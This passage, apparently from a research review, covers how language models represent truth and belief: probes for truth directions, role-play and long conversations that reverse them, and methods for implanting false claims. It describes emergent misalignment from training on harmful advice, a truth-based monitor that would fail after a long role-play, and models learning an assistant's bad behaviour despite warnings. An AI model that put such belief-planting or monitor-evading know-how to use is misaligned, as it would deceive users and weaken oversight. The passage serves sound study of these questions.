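All six models could identify the observer with the better record, but this never affected the choice Qwen3.8-27B made and always affected GPT-6 Sol's. Quality had little influence on any of them. Event time affected every model in the table, although it affected Claude Opus 4.7 far less than GPT-6 Sol. Qwen3.5-27B was almost as sensitive to the order of the text, which is irrelevant to who is right.

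A model that shows a near-zero effect for a feature in one test may still respond to it in another. GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to independence in the main comparison, but in another test it changed 42.3 percent of its choices when a second report came from a separate observation. Larger effects aren't necessarily better, since most of these disputes have no single right answer. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the dispute, all six models were right at least 96.8 percent of the time.

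Reminding a model of the relevant facts can help it use them. Across all 500 worlds, swapping the track records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 1.0 percentage point. The effect rose to 25.6 points when the prompt restated the facts about each observer and report, and to 64.4 points when it organized them by source and added a rule for weighing them. Much like the models that applied a fact-checking habit to questions about beliefs, this model had the information but did not treat it as relevant to the task. The same reminders had almost no influence on the effect of the swap in a smaller Qwen model.

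The benchmark mentions photographs only to vary the quality of the evidence, and describes them in words. A model that processes real images can also mistake how a thing looks for what it is. In *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) collected 904 pictures of everyday scenes with misleading appearances, such as a mug of milk that seems upside down because the milk looks like its base. A model asked to put a straw in the mug may plan to turn it over first, which would spill the milk. On true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50 percent, GPT-5.5 averaged 51.3 percent at its basic setting and Gemini-3.5-Flash 80.7 percent. Their accuracy in planning actions was 43.9 and 63.6 percent. Another Gemini model helped write the questions and judged the longer answers, which may have favoured Gemini models. The pictures include flat things that look solid, but the study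 has no separate category for mirror reflections.

### Why names are not always interchangeable

If Superman is in the newsroom, so is Clark Kent, because where a person is doesn't depend on what anyone calls him. Likewise, a photograph of Superman is a photograph of Clark Kent, even if nobody who looks at it realises this.

Belief reports are referentially opaque, as the example of Lois Lane showed. She has no idea that Clark Kent is Superman, so "Lois believes Clark Kent flies" is false on the usual reading. The argument for it would go:

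1. Lois believes that Superman flies.
2. Superman is Clark Kent.
3. Therefore, Lois believes that Clark Kent flies.

The second step is true in the reality frame, but the conclusion needs it to be true in Lois's belief frame. Swapping the names relies on a fact she doesn't know. If somebody tells her that fact, the argument becomes much safer, because she can then draw the conclusion herself.

A belief report can also be read more loosely. Someone who knows that Clark Kent is Superman might point at Clark and say, "Lois believes that man can fly." The speaker is using his own words to pick out Clark and isn't suggesting that Lois would use them. A good test question therefore has to make the intended reading clear, for instance by asking whether Lois would answer yes to "Can Clark Kent fly?"

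A language model has to track more here than it does with a cup of two colours. It has to use the identity for questions about reality and ignore it for questions about what Lois believes. KaBLE's belief questions don't test this, because they repeat the same claim in the same words.

### What assertions alone can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) argue in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* that this kind of dependence on context also limits what any system can learn from text. They ask whether an "ungrounded" system, one that has only text and no access to the things the text is about, can learn which expressions mean the same thing.

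They give the system generous help. It may ask, for any two expressions in any context, whether they have the same value there. This stands in for *assertions*, such as a line in a computer program that asserts that two expressions are equal. The system has two parts. The first, μ, asks as many questions as it likes, but has to stop eventually and produce a representation of an expression. The second, δ, compares two representations in a given context and can't ask anything further. If [*e* | *c*] is the value of expression *e* in context *c*, the system succeeds when, for all expressions and contexts,

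[*e* | *c*] = [*e*′ | *c*] if and only if δ(μ(*e*), μ(*e*′), *c*) = "same".

The same system also has to work for every language in a given family, since it doesn't know in advance which language it faces.

The result depends on whether the languages are *strongly transparent*, which means that an expression has the same value in every context where it has one. Ordinary arithmetic is an example, because "2 + 2" is 4 in any calculation. A system can always succeed for such languages. To represent an expression *e*, it goes through all expressions in a fixed order and uses the first one that has the same value as *e*. If "4" comes first, then "2 + 2", "1 + 3" and "4" all get the representation "4", and δ only has to check whether two representations are identical. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches *e* itself.

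When an expression's value can change with its context, no such system exists for some families of languages. The proof uses programs that compare a number with a limit. In simplified form, each language but one has a hidden limit *m*, and the expression *e* is true in context number *n* if *n* is smaller than *m*. The remaining language has no limit, so *e* is true in every context.

1. Run the system on the language without a limit. It asks a finite number of questions, so there is a largest context number that it asks about. Call it *N*.
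2. Choose a language whose limit *m* is larger than *N*. Every question the system asked has the same answer in this language, so it builds the same representations.
3. Now compare *e* with "true" in context *m*. They have the same value in the language without a limit, but not in the other one.
4. Since the representations and the context are the same, δ has to give the same verdict for both languages. One of the verdicts is wrong.

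Asking more questions doesn't help, because the limit could always lie beyond the last one. Merrill and colleagues conclude that in such languages, assertions do not provide enough information to reproduce meaning fully. English is not strongly transparent, as the Superman example shows, and words such as "she" and "here" also refer to different things in different contexts.

The theorem requires perfect answers in an unlimited number of contexts for every language in the family, whereas a reader can make occasional mistakes and still be useful. If the contexts had a maximum length, a system could in principle check them all, although their number would grow exponentially with that length. A person given only the same answers would also fail unless they found out *m* in some other way. Real text also contains general statements, such as "there is no limit", which the system in the proof can't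 ask about. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a language model can learn how belief reports work in English. It does show that agreement on every example so far doesn't guarantee the right answer in a new context, and GPT-3.5 was in this situation when it got Ullman's altered stories wrong.

### Does context make meaning harder to learn in practice?

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2023) tested this question experimentally in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They trained language models from scratch on an artificial language based on simple logic, with symbols for true, false, "and", "or" and "not", and statements that two expressions are equal. In one version, every expression had the same value in all contexts. Another version was identical except that the surrounding symbols could change an expression's value.

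In the transparent version, both models that predict the next symbol and models that fill in missing ones learned which expressions were equivalent. They did much worse in the context-dependent version. Since the two languages otherwise matched, this is good evidence that context dependence made equivalence harder to learn. It doesn't confirm the theorem, which concerns what is possible with unlimited questions, not how well a given network learns from a limited amount of text.

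The researchers then tested existing models, including GPT-2 and BERT, on referential opacity in English. If the mayor is Ben's aunt, "Anna met the mayor" and "Anna met Ben's aunt" are either both true or both false. But "Anna wants to meet the mayor" can be true while "Anna wants to meet Ben's aunt" is false, because Anna may not know that the mayor is Ben's aunt. A model that represents the meaning of these sentences should treat only the first pair as equivalent. The models did not represent this distinction well.

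BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019, so their failure is weak evidence about current systems. Asking a current chatbot about Lois and Superman would not settle the question either, because philosophers have discussed the example for decades and the model could repeat the answer from its training data.

A better test would use invented people. Suppose a text states that the librarian is the masked singer, that Anna doesn't know this, and that Anna believes the masked singer is left-handed. The question is whether Anna would say that the librarian is left-handed. In a second version, Anna learns the secret, which should change the answer. A third version states that Anna *knows* that the masked singer is left-handed, then asks whether the librarian is in fact left-handed. The answer is yes, because "knows" is factive (what Anna knows must be true) and the librarian and the masked singer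 are the same person. A model that had only learned to reject any swap of names would get this wrong.

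## What internal signals of truth show in fiction, role-play and long conversations

A model's answer about Anna's cup shows which frame the model used, but not whether it also represents that Anna is wrong. Researchers have looked for a more direct signal inside models. In many models, activations for true and false statements tend to separate along one direction, the *truth direction*. If this signal tracked the actual world in every context, researchers could use it to detect when a model playing a character says something false.

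But the signal might track something else. Suppose a model plays Anna, who believes the Moon is made of cheese, in a story where the Moon is made of ice.

| Claim | In the actual world | In the story | In Anna's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon is made of rock. | True | False | False |
| The Moon is made of ice. | False | True | False |
| The Moon is made of cheese. | False | False | True |

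A statement such as "Paris is in France" can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it is true in the actual world, in most stories and in almost everyone's opinion. Researchers have to test the signal on statements that are true by one of these standards and false by another.

### How researchers find a truth direction

The simplest method is the kind of subtraction that Lepori and colleagues used to tell probable events from impossible ones, applied to statements that people have labelled true or false. With activations usually taken at the last token, the direction is:

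θ = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements)

A probe then scores the activation *x* of a new statement:

p(*x*) = σ(θ · *x*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0). A new statement with activation (0.5, 3) gives θ · *x* = 1 and a score of about 0.73, so the probe rates the statement as more likely true than false. A *logistic probe* has nearly the same form, p(*x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), but a program adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels.

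In 2023, Marks and Tegmark built probes from the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements. The probes worked well across different sets of simple, uncontroversial statements. Moving activations along the direction of this difference also made a model more likely to call a false statement true, which suggests that the model uses the signal. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reviews this early work.

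Burns and colleagues had already proposed a method without labels in 2022. It uses pairs made up of a statement and its denial, with activations *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, and trains a probe to minimise the average of

[1 − p(*x*⁺) − p(*x*⁻)]² + min{p(*x*⁺), p(*x*⁻)}².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second term keeps the probe from giving both statements 0.5.

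Truth isn't the only property that meets these conditions. A probe that gave 1 to each statement Anna would agree with and 0 to its denial would also have zero loss. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar objection in 2023, with a proof, and showed that methods that don't use labels fail when truth is not the most prominent feature of the data.

### Why a model would keep track of truth

Learning to predict text doesn't require a model to label statements as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a truth direction may still form because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say later that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore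 predict the second one better.

They tested this idea by training very small models on artificial texts with four parts, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability ρ, both answers are correct. Otherwise, a program picks both at random. A model that knows the facts but ignores the first answer can only give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ. If it checks the first answer, it can be almost certain of the second in a true text and spread its guesses in a random one. With very many possible answers, this improves its predictions by an average of

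H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

For example, the improvement is about 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when ρ is 0.5.

The trained model does the check by subtraction. Leaving out the coefficients, it computes

(country the answer belongs to) − (country in the text) + (expected answer) − (answer in the text).

For France and Paris, the sum is France − France + Paris − Paris, where everything cancels, while for France and Rome it is Italy − France + Paris − Rome, where nothing does. True texts therefore leave a shorter vector. The model then rescales all vectors to the same length, which enlarges whatever else the short ones contain, including the prediction of the second answer. As a result, the model predicts that answer more confidently after a true statement, and a linear probe can separate true from false texts. In training, the models memorised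 the facts quickly and developed this separation later.

"True" here means only that an answer is the one that usually follows a subject in the training data. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weaker than it looks. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which people had labelled events, and found that two events from one article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels follow FactBank, where a false event is one that didn't happen. The sentence "The factory did not close" can be true even though the closing is labelled false, so the pattern may only show that some articles contain many statements that something didn't happen.

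If the explanation is right, a truth direction partly reflects the kind of text or speaker, so fiction and role-play should be able to shift it.

### How earlier sentences change the signal

Schouten and colleagues tested Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Some of their texts describe a picture that isn't given to the model. One text states that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct, or incorrect, description of the picture. The probe then scores the claim that the children are wet.

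A model's stored knowledge can't determine what is in an unseen picture, so any informed score has to come from the text. The table shows the average scores that logistic probes on Llama 2 7B gave to claims that follow from the earlier sentences. The science questions come from school tests, so their answers may already be part of the model's stored knowledge.

| Earlier sentences | Picture descriptions | Science questions |
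|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Supporting, and called correct | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Supporting, but called incorrect | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The signal clearly follows the text, but for pictures it changes little whether the text endorses the description or rejects it. This is partly reasonable, because if there are really three children in the water, the description is wrong but the children are still wet. Even so, a drop from 0.90 to 0.81 is small and suggests that the probe responds to descriptions the text only mentions.

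For probes trained on claims without context, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often changed the score about as much as a relevant sentence did. Training the probes on claims in context reduced the effect of irrelevant text to roughly 40 to 80 percent of that of a relevant sentence.

The researchers then moved the activations of earlier, true premises towards "false" in Llama 2 13B. The scores of claims that followed from those premises fell by up to about 10 percentage points. The model therefore seems to use the signal when it draws conclusions, although the effect is modest.

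Context can also change the truth direction itself. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that the truth directions with and without added context are perpendicular in the early layers and converge in the middle ones. Adding context generally increases the separation between true and false statements, and relevant context usually has more effect than random context. A probe trained on isolated statements may therefore use a slightly wrong direction when the model is partway through a story.

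### Real cities after a list of fictional ones

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fictional and made-up statements would make 21 open models less likely to treat real facts as true. Some statements were true in a fictional world, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which comes from a cartoon. Others, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", used names made up by a program and so weren't true even in fiction.

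Each model judged whether real statements were true, false or neither. It then judged them again after reading 100 fictional or made-up statements. The table shows the median share of truths that the models accepted the first time but not the second.

| Statements in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up names, spelled like real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Made-up names, spelled like fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
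| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fictional, and true in their stories | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Statements about familiar fictional places were less disruptive than statements about invented cities. A model that recognises Bikini Bottom can treat the list as fiction without changing what it accepts as true about real cities, but it has no familiar category for a list of unknown cities. The format may add to the effect, because a hundred meaningless statements could suggest that "neither" is the expected answer.

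Dies and colleagues also report a version with probes, in which at most 8 percent of the truths changed classification. They relabelled fictional or made-up statements as true and retrained the probe, but the activations for the real statements stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that the models were more stable internally than in their answers. To see how reading about Bikini Bottom affects a model's representation of Paris, they would have to read the activations for Paris after the fictional list.

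### Conversations that reverse the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did take readings after long contexts. They worked at Google DeepMind, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic probe trained on basic science questions gave each answer a score φ. They summarised a set of questions with the margin

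margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)].

A positive margin means the factual answers score higher, and a negative one means the order has reversed.

The researchers first tested a short prompt that announced "opposite day" and gave two examples of wrong answers. The margin became negative even for science questions, so the probe had probably learned to identify the answer expected of the model, which is normally the factual one. To correct this, they added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to pick out factual answers whether or not the opposite-day rule applied.

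The new probe's readings still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma hadn't written either of these conversations, and the researchers simply presented them as its own past replies. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the topic of the conversation and had changed little for general science questions. The model's own answers followed much the same pattern:

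| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakra conversation is a clearer case than the consciousness questions, whose correct answers are debatable. The researchers count "no" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), but philosophers disagree about whether a language model could have them.

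Several variations suggest that the signal follows the role the model is playing. The readings changed in a similar way when Gemma itself wrote the replies in a version of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margin a good part of the way back, but not above zero.

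Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. The researchers made it appear that the model had written a science fiction story at the user's request, then asked their questions. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun changed the readings very little. One about a conscious language model also named Gemma changed them somewhat more.

This fits the way models choose a frame when a question doesn't name one. After a finished story, the user's next question is presumably about the actual world. In a role-play, the user seems to be asking the character, so the model is expected to answer as the character. Whether the role-play is still going on may therefore matter more than whether the text is labelled as fiction. One could test this by ending the chakra conversation with "End of scene" and asking again. The comparison covers just two stories and a handful of conversations,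 so it is only suggestive.

Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker effect, and the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it did no better than guessing on the consciousness questions even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't test it on the rest.

They also tried *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They found a direction in the activations just before the answer that made the model more likely to answer yes. Adding it still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made the model more likely to answer no to the chakra questions. An intervention that works in one long context may therefore fail in another.

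### Playing Darwin

If a model's representations can reverse in conversation, a model playing a Victorian scientist might represent Victorian errors as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They used 15 historical personas: ten real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Renaissance adviser. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B.

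One test uses two sets of claims for each persona, all of them false today. The person would have accepted the first set, which for Darwin includes "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." The second set covers similar topics, but the person would have known its claims were false. If a method raises the scores of both sets equally, it has only made falsehoods in general look truer. A larger rise for the accepted claims would suggest that the persona's views have affected the signal.

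The study covers five ways of changing a model:

- **Prompting:** instructions describe the character's identity, period, style and knowledge.
- **Examples in the prompt:** up to 32 questions and first-person answers give biographical details without naming the person.
- **Persona finetuning:** the researchers train the model on 300 questions with answers in character.
- **Character training:** they write a short description of the character's voice and worldview, train the model to prefer replies that fit it, then train it on the character's descriptions of itself.
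- **Emergent misalignment:** they train the model on narrow harmful material, mainly bad medical advice, and it begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

The last method doesn't produce a historical character. Sturgeon and colleagues included it for comparison because it seems to change a model more broadly than role-play does.

Prompting and persona finetuning made the model identify as the character in at least 98 percent of its answers, while the 32 examples did so in only about half.

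To compare models, the researchers rescaled the probe's score *s* for each one:

rescaled score = (*s* − F) / (T − F)

F and T are the model's average scores for ordinary false and true statements, so 0 is typical of a false statement and 1 of a true one. Two further tests measured the model's behaviour. In the first, the model has just made a false claim and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, the user asks a further question whose answer depends on the claim. The table gives the main results for Llama.

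| Training | What the score measures | Rise in score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | Claims the persona accepts | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | Claims the persona accepts, minus claims it rejects | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model finetuned to play Darwin was convincing, but it dropped Darwin's errors when someone questioned them, often while staying in character. False claims the persona accepted scored only 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for true claims it accepted.

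The finetuned models defended true claims from the persona's period 65 percent of the time but gave up false ones much more readily. The instructions for Darwin describe him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so a faithful Darwin could well back down when experts disagree. But modesty alone doesn't explain the difference between true and false claims.

After character training, models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Claims that are true today but that the persona would have rejected also scored lower on the probe, which didn't happen with prompting or persona finetuning.

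### How different is emergent misalignment?

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment changes a model's representation of truth more than any kind of role-play. The three rises in the table are poor evidence for this ranking because they measure different things. The persona finetuning figure is a simple increase. The character training figure is a difference between two sets of claims, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, the same measure gives 0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona finetuning. The emergent misalignment figure comes from layer 56 but covers only the two of 13 subjects with the largest rises, and the average over all 13 is about 0.11.

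The result for character training also depends on the probe. Training can rotate a truth direction, so the researchers retrained the probe on each finetuned model. At layer 56, the rise from character training is 0.201 with the retrained probe, 0.04 with the original model's probe, and 0.39 with the original direction but recalculated F and T. For emergent misalignment, the original probe gives larger rises than the retrained one, so that result doesn't depend on retraining the probe.

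The best evidence for a real difference is a separate comparison with equal amounts of training. The researchers trained one Llama model on bad medical advice and another to play Ada Lovelace, using 7,049 examples for each. The medical-advice model's probe scores rose by 0.44, and it defended its false claims 46 percent of the time. The Lovelace model's scores rose by 0.17, and it defended its false claims 3 percent of the time. The Lovelace model was trained with ordinary finetuning, so this comparison doesn't show whether emergent misalignment also goes deeper than full character training.

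Rotation of the truth direction is a poor measure of how far a model's worldview has changed. The researchers suggest that emergent misalignment gives the model a different worldview, while persona finetuning only points it to a character it already contains, because emergent misalignment rotates the truth direction and persona finetuning barely does. But character training rotates it even more than emergent misalignment does. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions, where 1 means no rotation, is 0.40 for character training and 0.58 for emergent misalignment.

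The behavioural results also need careful interpretation. The misaligned models defended false claims on every subject, including plain factual errors whose probe scores had hardly risen. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute this to a general rigidity. But the models defended false claims more often than true ones (56 versus 35 percent in Llama), so they weren't simply refusing to back down from any claim they had made.

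### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The internal signal of truth reversed in Lampinen's conversations, but in Sturgeon's experiments, Darwin's errors still registered as false when a model was prompted to play him. Both groups nonetheless describe role-play as less than a change in belief, and much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what they measured.

The two studies probe different parts of the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues probe the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply, where the character is speaking. Sturgeon and colleagues put a claim in the user's message and probe its last token. A signal that follows the current speaker could easily look different in the two places. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change much when they put the claims in the model's own turn, so location is unlikely to explain all of the difference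 between the two studies' findings.

The claims differ more. Lampinen's questions are about the topic of the conversation, and some of them contain the word "you". When "you" refers to a conscious character, the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" changes within the role, even if the model's representation of language models doesn't. Claims about the aether concern the world in general. The prompt for Darwin doesn't mention most of them, so the model has to infer that he would have accepted them. The science questions that stayed stable in Lampinen's study are in some ways a closer match to these claims.

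Relative changes also need to be distinguished from absolute ones. The table shows how prompting changed the raw probe scores at layer 30 in Sturgeon's study, before any rescaling.

| Claims | Change |
|---|---|
| Simple truths from any period | −2.38 |
| False, and the persona would reject them | −1.88 |
| False, but the persona would accept them | −0.91 |

Every truth score fell, even for simple truths, perhaps because the format of the text had changed. Scores for the persona's errors fell least, dropping 0.97 less than those for the other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues found such a gap with all four ways of creating a persona. At layer 56 it was larger for persona finetuning (0.93) than for character training (0.56), the reverse of their order on the rescaled measure.

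Lampinen's margin is also relative, because it compares two answers to the same question. It can become negative even if both answers have moved towards "false", and the consciousness conversation did move all answers somewhat that way. A negative margin shows that the non-factual answer now scores higher than the factual one, which is a stronger result than relative protection, but the non-factual answer may still score lower than an ordinary truth.

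To test why the two studies differ, a model could play Darwin in a long conversation about light and the aether, then answer yes-or-no questions about the aether and about unrelated Victorian errors. If the internal truth signal reversed only for the aether questions, the difference between the studies would come mainly from what the conversation had discussed. If it reversed for both sets, the long conversation would have drawn the model further into the role than a short prompt does.

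### What a probe can establish about belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that probes did not yet work as lie detectors. They repeated earlier experiments and found that the probes failed on negated statements, even when the training data included some negated statements. A probe that scores "Paris is in France" as true should score "Paris is not in France" as false. If it doesn't, it may have learned something simpler, such as whether two names often appear together.

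Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that the fault often lies in the model. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. However, a probe counted as successful if it ranked a true statement above a false one more than half the time, which is far less than a lie detector would need.

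Bao and colleagues also checked whether probes would seem to find a truth direction in a model that has none. On statements about animals, probes separated true from false perfectly in the trained Llama 3.1 8B. When they gave the same model random weights, the probes did little better than guessing, so the signal comes from what the model learned in training.

Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection is harder to answer with accuracy scores. A property such as "most people believe this" agrees with truth on nearly all simple statements, so a probe could track common opinion and still score very well. Sturgeon's claims help with one version of this problem. In Llama, a separate probe distinguished errors the persona would accept from errors it would reject with 95.2 percent accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. So "Darwin would say this" and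 "this is true" are different signals, at least when the model reads the claims on their own.

Models can represent several points of view. Schouten and colleagues describe work in which Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave models short stories about a character with a true or false belief. Linear probes could detect both whether the belief was true from the character's perspective and whether it was true from the perspective of someone who knew all the facts.

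Historical errors such as the aether can't show whether a model's internal signal tracks truth or modern consensus, because they are both false and rejected today. Separating the two would require claims that are true but that most of the training text gets wrong. A model might have no way to identify such claims, in which case it would not distinguish what is true from what reliable-looking text says.

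How models respond to challenges is a partial check on the probe scores. When challenged, the models finetuned on personas were more likely to defend claims with higher scores. They defended about 7 percent of claims scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27 percent of those scoring one above. The correlation is weak (0.21) but appears in 14 of the 15 personas. In the misaligned models, the scores did not predict which claims on the same subject the model would defend.

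A probe can therefore support a limited claim about belief, namely that a model distinguishes certain statements in certain contexts and that this distinction has some influence on what it infers and defends. Developers need more than this to monitor a model. A monitor that interrupted a conversation whenever the model represented its own answer as false could work well on questions about science. In the chakra conversation, it would have let the false answers through and interrupted the true ones.

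## Why training on a claim labelled false or fictional can still teach it

Developers sometimes train a model on text whose claims it should not adopt, such as the exhibition catalogue with the green cup. Even if every page warns that the real cup is blue, the model no longer has those pages when someone asks about the cup, so its answer depends on how training on them changed its weights. In recent experiments, models have often learned the claim without the warning.

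### What training on text rewards

During training, a model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it. The weights change to reduce the loss

L = − Σ log p(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. It doesn't measure whether the document is true, or whether the model would repeat its contents to somebody who asked.

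Suppose a document warns that the following story is invented, then states that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. To predict his name, the model could learn that Sheeran won *in documents with this kind of warning*, or it could learn that Sheeran won. Both can predict the document equally well, because the warning is there every time the claim appears in training. They would lead to different answers when a user later asks who won in a conversation that contains no warning.

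Other texts could force the model to learn the first version. If the training data also included ordinary reports that Noah Lyles won the race, a model that predicted Sheeran everywhere would do badly on them, so training would push it to use the warning. But a developer who finetunes a model only on documents about Sheeran's victory supplies no such reports.

A model can use the warning more easily when the document is in its prompt, because the warning and the claim are both still available when it answers the question. Attention heads can retrieve them together, much as they retrieve what a character saw earlier in a story.

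### Six false claims with warnings attached

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, measured how much difference the warnings make. They invented six claims, including Sheeran's gold medal and a graduate-level Python textbook by Queen Elizabeth II, and tested each one as follows:

1. They generated varied documents that presented the claim as true.
2. They added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document, stating that its content was false and that nobody should believe it.
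3. They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim.
4. They asked each copy 50 questions of four types. Some were open-ended, some asked the model to fill a gap, and others checked that it wasn't just parroting the claim.

The *belief rate* is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
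| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true facts | 39.9% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four percentage points. Belief stayed about as high when the researchers also put a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, had the same problem.

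The model mostly rejected the claims when it was given the same documents in a prompt, so it can't have misinterpreted the warnings. But it didn't apply those warnings to what it learned when it was trained on the documents.

People can also come to believe a false statement by encountering it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Based on that research, Mayne and colleagues think warnings like theirs cancel the effect in people, but they are unsure whether this lasts.

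### Corrections, denials and other labels

Telling the model what really happened reduced its belief in a false claim more than telling it that the claim was false. In the last row of the table, the documents about Sheeran also included the fact that Lyles had won. This probably works because it gives the model a competing answer to learn, whereas a warning provides no alternative to the false claim. Belief remained highest for the more plausible claims.

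Denying the claim within the sentence worked much better. For two claims, the researchers wrote new documents that naturally described the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief was 0 percent for one claim and 7 percent for the other. To predict such a sentence, the model has to learn "not" as part of the statement about Sheeran, whereas a warning in a separate sentence leaves the false statement intact.

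The 7 percent came from a claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, works as a dentist. The finetuned model denied this when asked open-ended questions but still tended to fill in blanks with "dentist". Many training sentences about what Holloway was *not* had linked him to dentistry. When the researchers excluded words related to dentistry from the loss, belief fell to 1.6 percent.

Mayne and colleagues also tested four other kinds of label on a smaller Qwen model. One marked the claim as fiction, and another gave it a 3 percent probability of being true. Average belief rose from 12.0 percent to more than 97 percent in every version, even with a label before and after each relevant sentence. If the model had learned the 3 percent label along with the claim, it should almost always have denied the claim.

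A model can also learn bad behaviour from training documents that include a warning against it. The researchers trained models on documents containing conversations with a badly behaved assistant. Each document began with a warning that the model should not respond like this. Qwen3-30B-A3B still misbehaved about as often as a version trained without the warnings, especially on questions similar to the examples. Not every model did this, but developers can't assume that a warning will stop a model from learning the behaviour.

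### Why the model doesn't keep the warning

A model might be unable to fit the documents without accepting the claim, or it might be able to fit them while rejecting the claim but tend not to. Mayne and colleagues tested which is the case, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015.

The first phase trained a model on documents with repeated warnings and on 150 open-ended questions about the eruption. The answers came from the original model, which had not been trained on the claim, so they denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The newly trained model learned to predict the documents while continuing to deny the claim. Its loss on new documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as for a model trained without the extra questions.

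In the second phase, they removed the questions and continued training on the documents. Belief in the eruption quickly rose.

The losses are equal, so the model can predict the documents just as well while denying the claim. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to learn one solution over others that fit the data, and that this bias favours treating the claim as true. This describes the result well, but they leave the source of the bias for later work. One possible source is that applying a claim everywhere takes a simpler change to the weights than applying it only after a warning.

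### How deeply a false claim can take hold

The training method in these experiments is *synthetic document finetuning*. A developer describes a world in which a claim is true, has a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and finetunes another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how far models believe claims implanted this way, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

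They used 24 false claims in four categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022. |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
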